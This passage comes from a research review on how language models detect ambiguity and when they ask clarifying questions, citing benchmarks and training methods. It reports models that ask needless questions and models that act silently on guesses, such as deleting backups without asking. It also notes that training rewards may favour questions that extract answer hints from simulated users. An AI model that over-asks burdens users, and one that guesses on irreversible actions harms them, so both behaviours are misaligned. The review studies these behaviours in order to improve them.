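A more basic weakness of plain sampling is that it can't detect ambiguity when the model always picks the same reading. If a model always takes "the square of A + B" to mean (A + B)², it will give the same answer every time. The entropy is then 0 bits, exactly as for a clear request, even though this is the case where a warning would be most useful.

A model can have a default reading without choosing it every time. The table gives the chance that ten sampled answers all agree, depending on how likely the model is to pick its default. It assumes that a request has two readings and that each reading always leads to one particular answer. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds in favour of the more likely word. The last column assumes that a single word decides between the readings.

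| Probability of the default | Entropy at temperature 1 | All ten agree, temperature 1 | All ten agree, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 3% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 35% | 88% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 90% | 99.9% |

Models showed strong defaults in the experiments on sentence structure and translation, and repeated sampling performed poorly on the database requests that Xu and colleagues tested.

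Clarification ensembling can get around this blind spot because it makes the model answer under readings it wouldn't have chosen. If one clarification specifies squaring only A, even a model that always defaults to the other reading will answer 13, and the pooled answers will have one bit of entropy. But someone has to write that clarification, and if a model does it, that model must be able to list the possible readings of the request. AMBROSIA tests this ability, and even recent models often fail at it.

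### Changing the words without understanding them

Another way to look for hidden readings is to rephrase the request and see whether the answers change. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a language model to do the rephrasing defeats the purpose. A model has to understand a sentence to paraphrase it, and understanding an ambiguous sentence usually means settling on one reading. For example, it might turn "delete the old logs and backups" into "remove outdated log files and outdated backups". The answers would then agree because the paraphrase has only one reading.

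They therefore make small changes to the question that can be made without understanding it. In one version, fixed rules replace words with dictionary synonyms, expand "who's" to "who is", change "who" to "which person", or add a phrase such as "According to the passage" at the start. The other version uses the model's internal signals to find the three words that most affect its answer, and changes only those. Both versions collect five answers to the original question and one to each altered question. A separate model judges which answers agree, and the more the pooled answers disagree, the higher the ambiguity score.

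Chen and colleagues compared these detectors with asking the model directly and with three sampling methods. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, so guessing scores 0.5. Of the two text datasets, Abg-CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, and the other pairs each AmbigQA question with a Wikipedia passage.

| Model | Abg-CoQA: best baseline | Abg-CoQA: rules | Abg-CoQA: internal signals | AmbigQA: best baseline | AmbigQA: rules | AmbigQA: internal signals |
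|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

None of these detectors is good enough to decide when an assistant should interrupt its user. On Abg-CoQA, the new methods beat every baseline, but the test had only 200 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 0.08. On AmbigQA, the rules did worse than the best baseline for two of the three models, and the version with internal signals was ahead by at most 0.005. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long passage makes the model more likely to settle on one reading, however the question is worded. Su and Cardie similarly found that models mostly asked fewer clarifying questions when given passages.

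The method worked better on AQuA, which has questions about photos where it may be unclear which object the user means. The rules reached 0.75 to 0.79 there. This kind of uncertainty is closer to underspecification than to lexical or structural ambiguity.

The main evidence against paraphrasing also comes from AQuA and from one small model. When the researchers replaced their altered questions with a language model's paraphrases, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.64, about what plain sampling achieved. The answers to ambiguous questions also varied less than they did without rephrasing. That fits the argument, although a paraphrase might also make a model's answers more consistent by fixing awkward wording. On text, the researchers had a language model apply the same fixed rules, and the score dropped by less than 0.02, which could easily be chance.

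The rules take synonyms only from a word's most frequent dictionary meaning, so replacing an ambiguous word can limit it to one reading, just as a paraphrase can. Structural ambiguity should survive better, since "erase the old logs and backups" can be grouped in the same two ways as the original. Chen and colleagues checked that their changes preserved meaning by measuring how similar the texts were before and after. For the text questions, they included the whole passage in the comparison, so a high similarity is weak evidence that the question itself kept its meaning.

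Small changes in wording don't remove the blind spot either. With Gemma on AQuA, the rules caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Of the 164 questions they missed, 154 had an unclear referent, and 69 of those got at most two different answers across all the variations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes picks one object without saying so. Of the 46 clear questions that were flagged, 22 were counting questions, which are clear but hard, like the one about pi.

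At these rates, if one request in ten were ambiguous, about three-quarters of the requests flagged as ambiguous would be clear. At least half of AQuA's questions are ambiguous, so the problem is less visible in that test.

Chen and colleagues also used the detector to improve answers. Their system shows Qwen3 4B the rewordings that affected it most, along with its answers to them, and tells it to give a single answer. Accuracy on AmbigQA rose from 12 to 27 percent for ambiguous questions and from 16 to 34 percent for clear ones. The larger gain on clear questions suggests that the system mostly helps with questions that are difficult for the model. A user who asks an ambiguous question may get a better answer, but won't learn that the question had another reading.

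## Why do models answer instead of asking, and can training change that?

Detecting ambiguity helps the user only if the model then does something about it, and most models just answer unless the prompt invites a question. There are four plausible explanations:

- People who rate responses may prefer an answer to a question.
- The examples that models learn from may contain few clarifying questions.
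- Developers may tell models to make reasonable assumptions.
- Benchmarks usually give credit only for an answer.

Researchers have tested the first two explanations indirectly. They have tested the third for prompts, but apparently not for the guidelines developers use in training. The explanation about benchmarks is so far only an argument.

### Rating a question before the user replies

After learning from general text, chat models usually go through preference training, in which people compare possible responses to the same message and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this process teaches models to answer instead of asking. Raters see only the next response, so an answer based on a guess looks more complete to them than a clarifying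 question.

Their example is a request with the word "football", and both GPT-4 and Gemini assumed one meaning. The invented request "How long is a football game?" shows how the labels work. The answer is 90 minutes for soccer and 60 for American football. Suppose a rater who is thinking of soccer compares the answer "90 minutes" with the question "Do you mean soccer or American football?" The answer is correct and the question provides no information yet, so the rater may well prefer the answer. If most raters think of soccer, the training data will mark the answer as better.

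Zhang and colleagues instead assign the label after the user has replied, a method they call double-turn labelling. They simulate one user for each known answer, let each user reply to the clarifying question, and check what the model says next.

| | "90 minutes" | "Do you mean soccer or American football?" |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn rater who means soccer | Complete and correct | No answer yet |
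| Simulated user who means soccer | Gets the right answer | Gets the right answer after replying |
| Simulated user who means American football | Gets the wrong answer | Gets the right answer after replying |
| Users satisfied | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Now the clarifying question wins. If the model had ignored the users' replies and told them both "90 minutes", the clarifying question and the direct answer would have tied, and ties go to the direct answer. The two also tie when the user's question is clear and the model can answer it correctly, so the labels favour answering directly.

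This scheme gives every reading the same weight, however rare. If 95 out of 100 real users meant soccer, the answer "90 minutes" would satisfy 95 of them but score only one out of two. That could teach a model to ask more often than most users would like.

The researchers then used a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, it maximises:

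log σ(β × [log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − log(P(b)/P₀(b))])

P₀ is a response's probability before this training, and P is its probability now. The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. In the football example, the value rises as the clarifying question becomes more likely and "90 minutes" becomes less likely.

### What the new labels achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using clarifying questions written by GPT-4 as starting examples. They tested the models on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 playing the users. The table shows how often each version asked a clarifying question and what F1 score it got. F1 is highest when a model gives every expected answer and no wrong ones.

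| Version | Asked (%) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on GPT-4's questions | 100 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences added | 100 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences added | 100 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Can ask or answer, no preference training | 12–43 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
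| Can ask or answer, double-turn preferences added | 56–61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The single-turn preferences came from a reward model, a program trained on 3.8 million comparisons to score responses. Models trained on double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than those trained on single-turn preferences. But both versions asked for clarification on every question, including the clear ones, so the gain comes from better clarifying questions, not better decisions about when to ask.

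The gain was also larger for clear questions (6.7 to 7.3 points) than for ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0 points), although a question with only one answer shouldn't need clarification. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. The training may instead have favoured questions that drew hints from the simulated users, who had been shown the answer. In the final test, the researchers counted replies containing the exact answer as failures, but a reply can reveal much about the answer without stating it. Real users who ask a factual question usually can't provide such hints.

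The last two rows are closer to ordinary use because the model could choose whether to ask. Llama 2 asked for clarification on 12 percent of questions before training on double-turn labels and 56 percent after. Its choices after training matched AmbigQA's human labels 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices at the same asking rate. These figures imply that it asked about roughly 58 percent of the ambiguous questions and 53 percent of the clear ones. Before training, it asked about at most about 30 percent of the clear ones, and that assumes it asked about none of the ambiguous ones. So the training made it ask many more needless questions, at least by the human labels.

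Zhang and colleagues had a somewhat different goal. They wanted the model to ask when a reply would help it find the answer. They also measured how well the model picked out clear questions it could answer correctly without help. It scored 61.9 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for random choices.

None of these results directly tests whether raters cause models to answer instead of asking. The single-turn reward model ranked clarifying questions only against each other, not against answers. Its mixed results suggest only that single-turn preferences are a poor guide to which question to ask. A direct test would show people the same pairs of responses before and after the user's reply and check whether their preference changed.

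### Too few examples to learn from

In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) say that ordinary training doesn't teach models to point out ambiguity. They add that a model can miss an ambiguity because it lacks information about the alternatives. For example, a model that has information about only one national championship would treat a question about "the national championship" as clear.

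Their method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), therefore relies on what the model itself finds ambiguous:

1. The model responds to AmbigQA's training questions, and the researchers separate the ones it handles correctly from the rest.
2. For each of the rest, the model writes a more specific version of the question. If this makes the question much less uncertain for the model, the researchers treat the original as ambiguous, whatever the human label.
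3. The model writes a clarification request for each question treated as ambiguous. In another version of APA, the request comes from a fixed list.
4. The researchers train the model on these requests and on an equal number of questions it already handled correctly.

The measure in the second step is H(original) − H(specific), where H is the average entropy of the model's predictions for each token of the question. In one example, the model changed "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition of the book by Aldous Huxley. It then asked which edition the user wanted. The measure is rough because "Huxley" is easy to predict after "Aldous", which lowers the average whether or not the original question was ambiguous.

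The next table gives results for Llama 2 7B on two datasets that weren't used in training. The "clear" F1 score falls if the model answers wrongly or asks needlessly. The "ambiguous" F1 score measures how well the model recognises ambiguous questions by asking about them.

| Method | SituatedQA (places): clear | SituatedQA (places): ambiguous | AmbigTriviaQA: clear | AmbigTriviaQA: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
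| Ordinary prompt | 30 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Prompt that explains how to handle ambiguity | 7 | 32 | 27 | 68 |
| Training on all 10,036 human-labelled examples | 38 | 41 | 58 | 71 |
| APA, 3,088 examples | 41 | 43 | 59 | 76 |

The prompt about ambiguity made the model ask far too often. The model scored 68, barely above the 67 it would get by always asking on a balanced set.

Training worked much better. With the ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention ambiguity, the model went from never asking to scoring 76 after training on about 1,500 clarification requests and the same number of ordinary answers. So a lack of examples is easy to fix, but this doesn't show that it was the original cause, because training could also override a habit that came from raters. Kim and colleagues base their argument on how models behave, not on a count of the clarifying questions in their training data.

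APA also did better than training on three times as many human-labelled examples, which supports the idea that a model learns more from the ambiguities it can recognise.

Kim and colleagues measured how often the model, after training, asked for clarification on clear questions that it had answered correctly before. APA had the lowest rate of the trained methods overall. The measure excludes clear questions that the model had got wrong before training, so it understates how often users would see needless requests.

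The scores also don't show whether the requests are useful. The version with a fixed list generally did better than the one that wrote its own requests, so a model can score well with a stock phrase. In this test, only a clarification request counted as correct for an ambiguous question. Kim and colleagues considered it impractical to give all the answers because there can be very many, but for a question with two readings, giving both answers would often be more helpful.

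Both groups trained their models on factual questions, few of which are lexically or structurally ambiguous. A model that has learned to ask which edition a user means may still not ask whether an instruction applies to all the backups or only the old ones.

A model can also use examples, rather than questions, to find out what a user wants. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) introduced AmbiBench, an early test of how people and models deal with unclear tasks. Participants worked through episodes of up to 20 examples. Each case had only two possible tasks, and the paper warns that a real request may fit many more.

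### What developers ask for

The third explanation is that models do what their developers tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for their models' behaviour, and neither simply tells its models to make assumptions. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

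OpenAI made smaller changes in August 2026, described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the document is now based on faithfulness to what people intend rather than literal obedience. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". He summarises the advice on ambiguous questions as to cover all the bases if possible and seek clarification as needed.

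The new version also allows some assumptions. In an example reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them.

The guidance is stricter when the model is about to act. In an example that thezvi reproduces, a user orders chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The good response is to ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without mentioning it is bad, and so is adding the note without asking. (He finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts.)

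Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to look for "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want without making too many assumptions of its own, and says that "Claude should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." In its example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so a single word could be too literal a response.

The effect of Anthropic's guidance depends heavily on what counts as "genuine" ambiguity. A model that dismisses the less common reading, as Qwen3-32B did with the damaged machinery, could delete last night's backup without asking and still be following the guidance as it interprets it.

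Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the guidelines describe, so the guidelines alone can't explain what models do. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same model on guidelines with and without a passage about asking. There is better evidence that prompts affect whether a model asks, since Kim and colleagues' model, before its extra training, asked only when the prompt mentioned ambiguity.

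### Scores that reward a guess

Most benchmarks accept one answer per question and provide no reply if the model asks for clarification. When a question has two readings, a model that picks the accepted one 60 percent of the time scores 0.6 on average, while a model that asks which reading is meant scores 0. Even a guess that is right one time in ten scores better than asking. If developers choose between versions of a model by such scores, they will tend to keep the one that guesses.

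The incentive to answer instead of asking is real, but how much it affects models' behavior is unknown. Researchers could test this by developing two versions of the same model, choosing one by ordinary scores and the other by scores that give credit for useful questions, and then comparing how often each asks questions.

### Rewarding useful questions

The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning if the only reward is for the final answer. A clarifying question may lead to a reward after the user replies, but that reward doesn't show whether the question helped. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 address this.

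In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) train a model on recorded conversations, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. In each conversation, the model reasons about possible answers or asks clarifying questions. They report major gains in reward and language quality over earlier methods, including DPO. However, all the conversations have a fixed length, so a needless question doesn't make them longer, as it would make a real user's conversation longer.

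*SpeakRL* (2025) covers both when to ask and what to ask. The model learns to use special markers to separate its private reasoning about what it is unsure of from its questions to the user. Another language model rates the quality of each question, and the rating forms part of the reward. If the rating depends mainly on wording, this could reward well-phrased but unnecessary questions.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards each question for how much it helps. Its method, CIGAsk, compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the clarification:

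reward = log [P(correct answer | with clarification) / P(correct answer | without it)]

The reward is 0.93 bits if the user's reply raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, but only about 0.015 bits if the reply raises it from 0.95 to 0.96. A separate, fixed model calculates the probabilities so that the reward doesn't drift as the model being trained changes.

So this part of the reward gives almost nothing for a needless question, but doesn't penalise it. The total reward also includes the score for the final answer and a term that depends on whether the model asked a question. The balance between these terms determines whether asking an unnecessary question increases the total. A question that gets the user to hint at the answer would also earn a high reward, and this same weakness may have inflated Zhang and colleagues' results.

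Better final answers are therefore not enough to show that a model has learned when to ask. Researchers would also have to report how often it asks about clear requests, before and after training.

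## What does a wrong reading cost, and when is it worth asking?

Every clarifying question takes some of the user's time, so whether one is worth asking depends on how likely the model is to guess right and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### A rule for asking

Suppose the likeliest reading of an instruction has probability p of being the one the user meant. A wrong reading costs L and a question costs c. If the model acts on the likeliest reading without asking, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the cost is just c. The model should therefore ask when

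(1 − p) × L > c

Equivalently, the model should ask when p is below 1 − c/L. The next table shows two cases with invented values for c and L, in minutes of the user's time.

| | Reversible edit | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong reading, L | 4 | 480 |
| Cost of a question, c | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of acting when p is 90% | 0.4 | 48 |
| Ask when p is below | 75% | 99.8% |

A model that is 90 percent sure should go ahead with the edit but ask about the deletion.

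The rule uses a single figure for L, although one mistake can be far worse than another. Suppose "delete the old logs and backups" has a 90 percent chance of meaning all the backups. If the model deletes them all, it has a 10 percent chance of making a mistake that loses the user 480 minutes, so the expected loss is 48 minutes. If it deletes only the old backups, it has a 90 percent chance of making the user send a second request, which might take two minutes, so the expected loss is 1.8 minutes. A model that can't ask should therefore act on the less likely reading here.

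### What the rule assumes

The rule needs a calibrated p, so when a model gives 90 percent, it should be right 90 percent of the time. A model that reports 99.9 percent when the true figure is 90 would delete the backups without asking. The threshold for deletion is also too fine to be practical, because it would take hundreds of test cases to tell whether a model is right 99.8 percent of the time or only 99. For permanent actions that could do serious harm, the rule amounts to asking whenever a second reading is plausible.

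The model must also have noticed the second reading. If it hasn't, it will treat p as 100 percent and never ask.

The rule also assumes that the user's answer settles which reading they meant. If only a share q of the model's questions settle this, the model should ask when q × (1 − p) × L > c. In the CLAMBER tests, human raters found about half of ChatGPT's questions helpful. If q is one half, the threshold for the reversible edit falls from 75 to 50 percent. The likelier of two readings always has at least a 50 percent chance of being right, so asking about that edit would never be worthwhile.

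Finally, the rule gives every question the same penalty. The tenth question in a row should probably have a larger penalty than the first, because users get tired and may start answering without reading carefully.

### Coding tasks with the details removed

Experiments mostly measure how often a guess fails, which gives some information about p but little about L. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. GPT-4o summarised each report so vaguely that a coding agent shouldn't be able to solve the problem from the summary. One summary mentions a method that fails on a certain kind of input but doesn't name the method.

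The tasks therefore test missing detail, and any lexical or structural ambiguity in them is incidental. Vijayvargiya and colleagues draw the same distinction themselves.

They compared three settings. In the first, the agent received the full report. In the second, it received only the summary and could not ask questions. In the third, it received the summary and was told in the prompt that the user had more details and that it should ask for them. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full report and the names of the files that needed changing.

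All six models solved significantly more tasks when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, with gains of up to 74 percent. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the score it got with the full report, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80 percent, DeepSeek-V2 reached 59 percent and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent. Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6 percent of the tasks when it could ask, and Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8 percent. The paper reports 41.8 percent for Sonnet 4 in one place, but a breakdown elsewhere implies about 62 percent.

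Asking improved the chance of a working program, but it took more steps. Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps with questions and 65 without.

In a second experiment, the agent received either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it asked during its first three turns. The mild prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one said its success depended on having all the details.

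| Model | Mild: summary | Mild: full report | Strong: summary | Strong: full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Sonnet 4 got better at asking in the right cases without asking more often about full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves about as many ordinary SWE-bench tasks as Sonnet 4. These models are all more than a year old.

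The test should also be easier than spotting a second reading. A summary with no error message or file name looks incomplete, but "delete the old logs and backups" looks complete even though "old" may not apply to the backups.

Models can ask users fewer questions by looking for the answers first. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code, then asked about what they couldn't find there. When models were required to ask questions, Sonnet 4 asked roughly four per task and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they obtained similar amounts of information. An agent told to delete backups could check whether any recent ones exist before asking the user about them.

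### How an early guess persists

A wrong reading can do more harm as a conversation continues. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. One database request begins with "Let's find large stores". In later messages, the user explains that size means the number of products and that a large store has more than the average. A model that writes a query after the first message has to guess what "large" means.

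Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39 percent lower on average when the user sent the instruction in pieces over several messages than when the user sent the complete instruction at once. When the user sent all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95 percent of their performance with the complete instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models' best runs were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

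Laban and colleagues identify several likely causes. Models offer a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers even after the user supplies the missing details. Repeating all the earlier details in every message recovered part of the lost performance. Telling the model at the start that details would arrive gradually improved performance by only about 1 percent.

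In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind AmbiEnt) explain the drop differently. They attribute it to a gap between what users intend and how models understand them, rather than a lack of ability, and report a method that significantly reduces the drop. On either account, a model that starts with the wrong idea of the task may not recover when the user explains it.

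These tasks also involve missing detail rather than competing readings, and the newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the result gives a reason to ask before the first attempt. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance dropped even when the user spread the instruction over just two messages. A user who corrects a wrong guess in the second message may therefore get a worse result than if the first message had been clear. Asking first also spreads the information over two messages, but the model then has no wrong answer of its own to build on. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start again with all the requirements in one instruction.

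### Guesses that build on one another

A search agent may have to make several guesses in a row, each depending on the last. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench to test this. The Decoder's report on search agents was about these tasks.

DiscoBench has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several searches to answer. It makes 463 steps unclear, usually by replacing a specific description with one that fits several candidates. In an invented example, a question asks where the lead actor in the film of a novel was born, but the novel has been filmed twice. An agent that picks the wrong film will look up the wrong actor. If the agent asks, a simulated user gives it a clue that identifies the right candidate.

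None of the benchmark's four categories covers lexical or structural ambiguity. In 38 percent of the unclear steps, several people or things fit the description. Another 23.5 percent leave out a version or date, 11.4 percent leave out a standard for comparison, and the remaining 27 percent contain a factual error.

The table covers five of the eleven models and gives the percentage of questions each answered correctly. "With a hint" means the prompt included an instruction to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary.

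| Model | No hint | With a hint | Unclear steps made clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1 | 50.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 53.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5 | 38.9 | 74.4 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1 | 24.2 | 45.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 42.9 |

The unclear steps cost these models between 27 and 40 percentage points, and the hint recovered less than a third of the loss.

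Tao and colleagues also found that when a model guessed at an unclear step after little or no searching, it passed the step 56.5 percent of the time. It passed 51.9 percent of the time when it searched heavily and then guessed, and 93.4 percent of the time when it searched and then asked the user. The researchers suggest that a model that keeps searching has often already found several candidates but doesn't ask the user.

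These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of asking. The models chose when to ask, so they may have asked at easier steps and searched longest at harder ones. The simulated user always had a clue that would resolve the ambiguity, but real users may not. The difference between the two kinds of guessing is small, and MiniMax did slightly better with more searching.

Even so, errors from guessing compound quickly. If a question has three unclear steps and the results at each are independent, a model that guesses would get all three right about 18 percent of the time (0.565³), and one that asks would do so about 81 percent of the time (0.934³). The first wrong guess also wastes the searches that follow it, so L is largest at the start of a long task.

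### Can a model estimate its chance of being right?

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks for a robot to test whether methods can decide when to ask. It defines an instruction as ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. In one pair, the ambiguous task is to pour coffee into "a mug" when there is a ceramic mug and a glass one, and the clear version specifies the ceramic mug. This example and the paper's other main examples are cases of underspecification.

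The researchers sort the tasks by what a robot should do about them:

- Preferences (42 percent): only the user knows which mug they want, so the robot should ask.
- Common sense (42.5 percent): the robot should know to toast bread in the toaster, so it should not ask.
- Safety (15.5 percent): the robot should know to use a microwave-safe plate. Ivanova and colleagues consider an obvious question more acceptable here, because a mistake could be dangerous.

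Under the rule, p is low for preference tasks and high for common-sense tasks, while L is high for safety tasks. But the scoring counts every question about a safety task as a mistake, as it does for common-sense tasks. A robot that asked about the plate because it was only 95 percent sure would lose credit, even if asking was the better choice under the rule.

Three of the five methods tested use conformal prediction, which checks how high a model scores the correct option in a set of solved examples. It uses these scores to set a cut-off that the correct option should pass in, say, 90 percent of cases. For a new task, the robot keeps every option above the cut-off. It acts if only one is left and asks for clarification if several are.

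All five methods did poorly. They tended to ask about nearly everything or nearly nothing, regardless of the task type. The researchers think this is because the models, especially OpenAI's, scored their first choice much higher than any other, so usually only one option passed the cut-off. A model this overconfident doesn't provide the calibrated p that the rule requires. Simply having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" was often more accurate. The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, so current ones may be better calibrated.

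*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) uses a language model as five evaluators, each of which scores an instruction from 0 to 10. One works through the instruction step by step. Another looks for words with several meanings ("retract"), unclear sentence structure and pronouns with no clear referent. The other three check for missing context, incomplete procedures ("adjust the position slightly") and safety risks.

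The detector then compares the five scores with those of 40 labelled examples:

distance = |average score − average for that class| + 0.5 × variance of the five scores

The detector calculates this once for the ambiguous examples and once for the clear ones. When the evaluators disagree, the variance makes an instruction look unusual. If the instruction fits only one class, the detector assigns it to that class. Otherwise, it labels the instruction uncertain. The robot can ask the surgeon about both ambiguous and uncertain instructions.

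In a test on 20 ambiguous and 20 clear instructions, the detector classified 82.5 percent correctly with Gemma 3 12B and 70 percent with Llama 3.2 11B. Only five of the instructions were in the linguistic category, which combines word meaning, sentence structure and unclear references. The detector caught all five with Gemma and three with Llama, but with so few examples, its true detection rate with Gemma could plausibly be as low as about half.

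The results have other problems. The paper doesn't say whether the 40 test instructions differ from the 40 labelled examples, and if they are the same, the scores are too high. Llama's results by category add up to 12 detected instructions, but its overall result is 16.

Both models missed two of the five instructions with a safety risk, where a wrong reading would do the most harm. The detector uses the same statistical threshold for every instruction. Taking potential harm into account would mean asking more readily before a cut than before a camera movement.

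### When context justifies a guess

Sometimes a model can estimate p from experience with the person giving the instructions. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a model builds structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions leave out the colour or the number of blocks. After "stack three blue blocks", for example, "stack two blocks" most naturally means two more blue ones.

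The instructions come from two simulated speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. The natural guess about what was left out is always right for Pia, but it is right for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model is shown which structure the speaker wanted, so it can work out whose omissions it can reliably fill by guessing.

A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. A wrong guess is 20 points worse than a right one. With L = 20 and c = 5, the rule is to ask when p is below 75 percent.

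| Speaker | Chance the natural guess is right | Expected points from guessing | Points after asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 100% | 10 | 5 | Guess |
| Lisa | 33% | −3.3 | 5 | Ask |

A few questions to Pia make sense while the model is still learning about her. After that, a good player should ask Lisa about missing details and stop asking Pia. None of the three models did this.

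| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4 |

Gemini lost about 59 points by asking Pia questions, nearly all of them unnecessary. GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake and asked too few questions. On Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, a player who always makes the natural guess loses 40 points, while one who always asks and builds correctly gains 60.

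The models' confidence reflected at least some of the difference between the speakers. In a separate experiment without questions, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each attempt. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's was 0.1 lower. GPT-5.1 adjusted its confidence the most, yet it had asked almost no questions. This resembles Su and Cardie's finding that models call a question ambiguous and then answer it anyway.

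The penalty for asking a question did affect behaviour. In a pilot without one, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. In an earlier version of the game, people who asked at least once questioned Lisa in 37.1 percent of trials and Pia in 27.5 percent, although they never received an answer.

The game tests underspecification, but the same reasoning applies to attachment. If a user has said "old logs and backups" ten times and each time meant old backups, not all backups, an agent that remembers this has good reason to choose that reading again. For a permanent deletion, though, ten cases still provide far less than the 99.8 percent certainty in the earlier example.

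### Asking, stating an assumption or listing readings

The rule covers only two options, asking and acting silently. A model can also act and state its assumption, which helps the user catch a mistake. Suppose the statement takes 0.1 minutes to read and lets the user correct a wrong edit in one minute instead of four. The table shows the expected time in minutes for each option when p is 90 percent, using the earlier figures.

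| Response | Reversible edit | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | 0.4 | 48 |
| Act and state the assumption | 0.2 | 48.1 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 |

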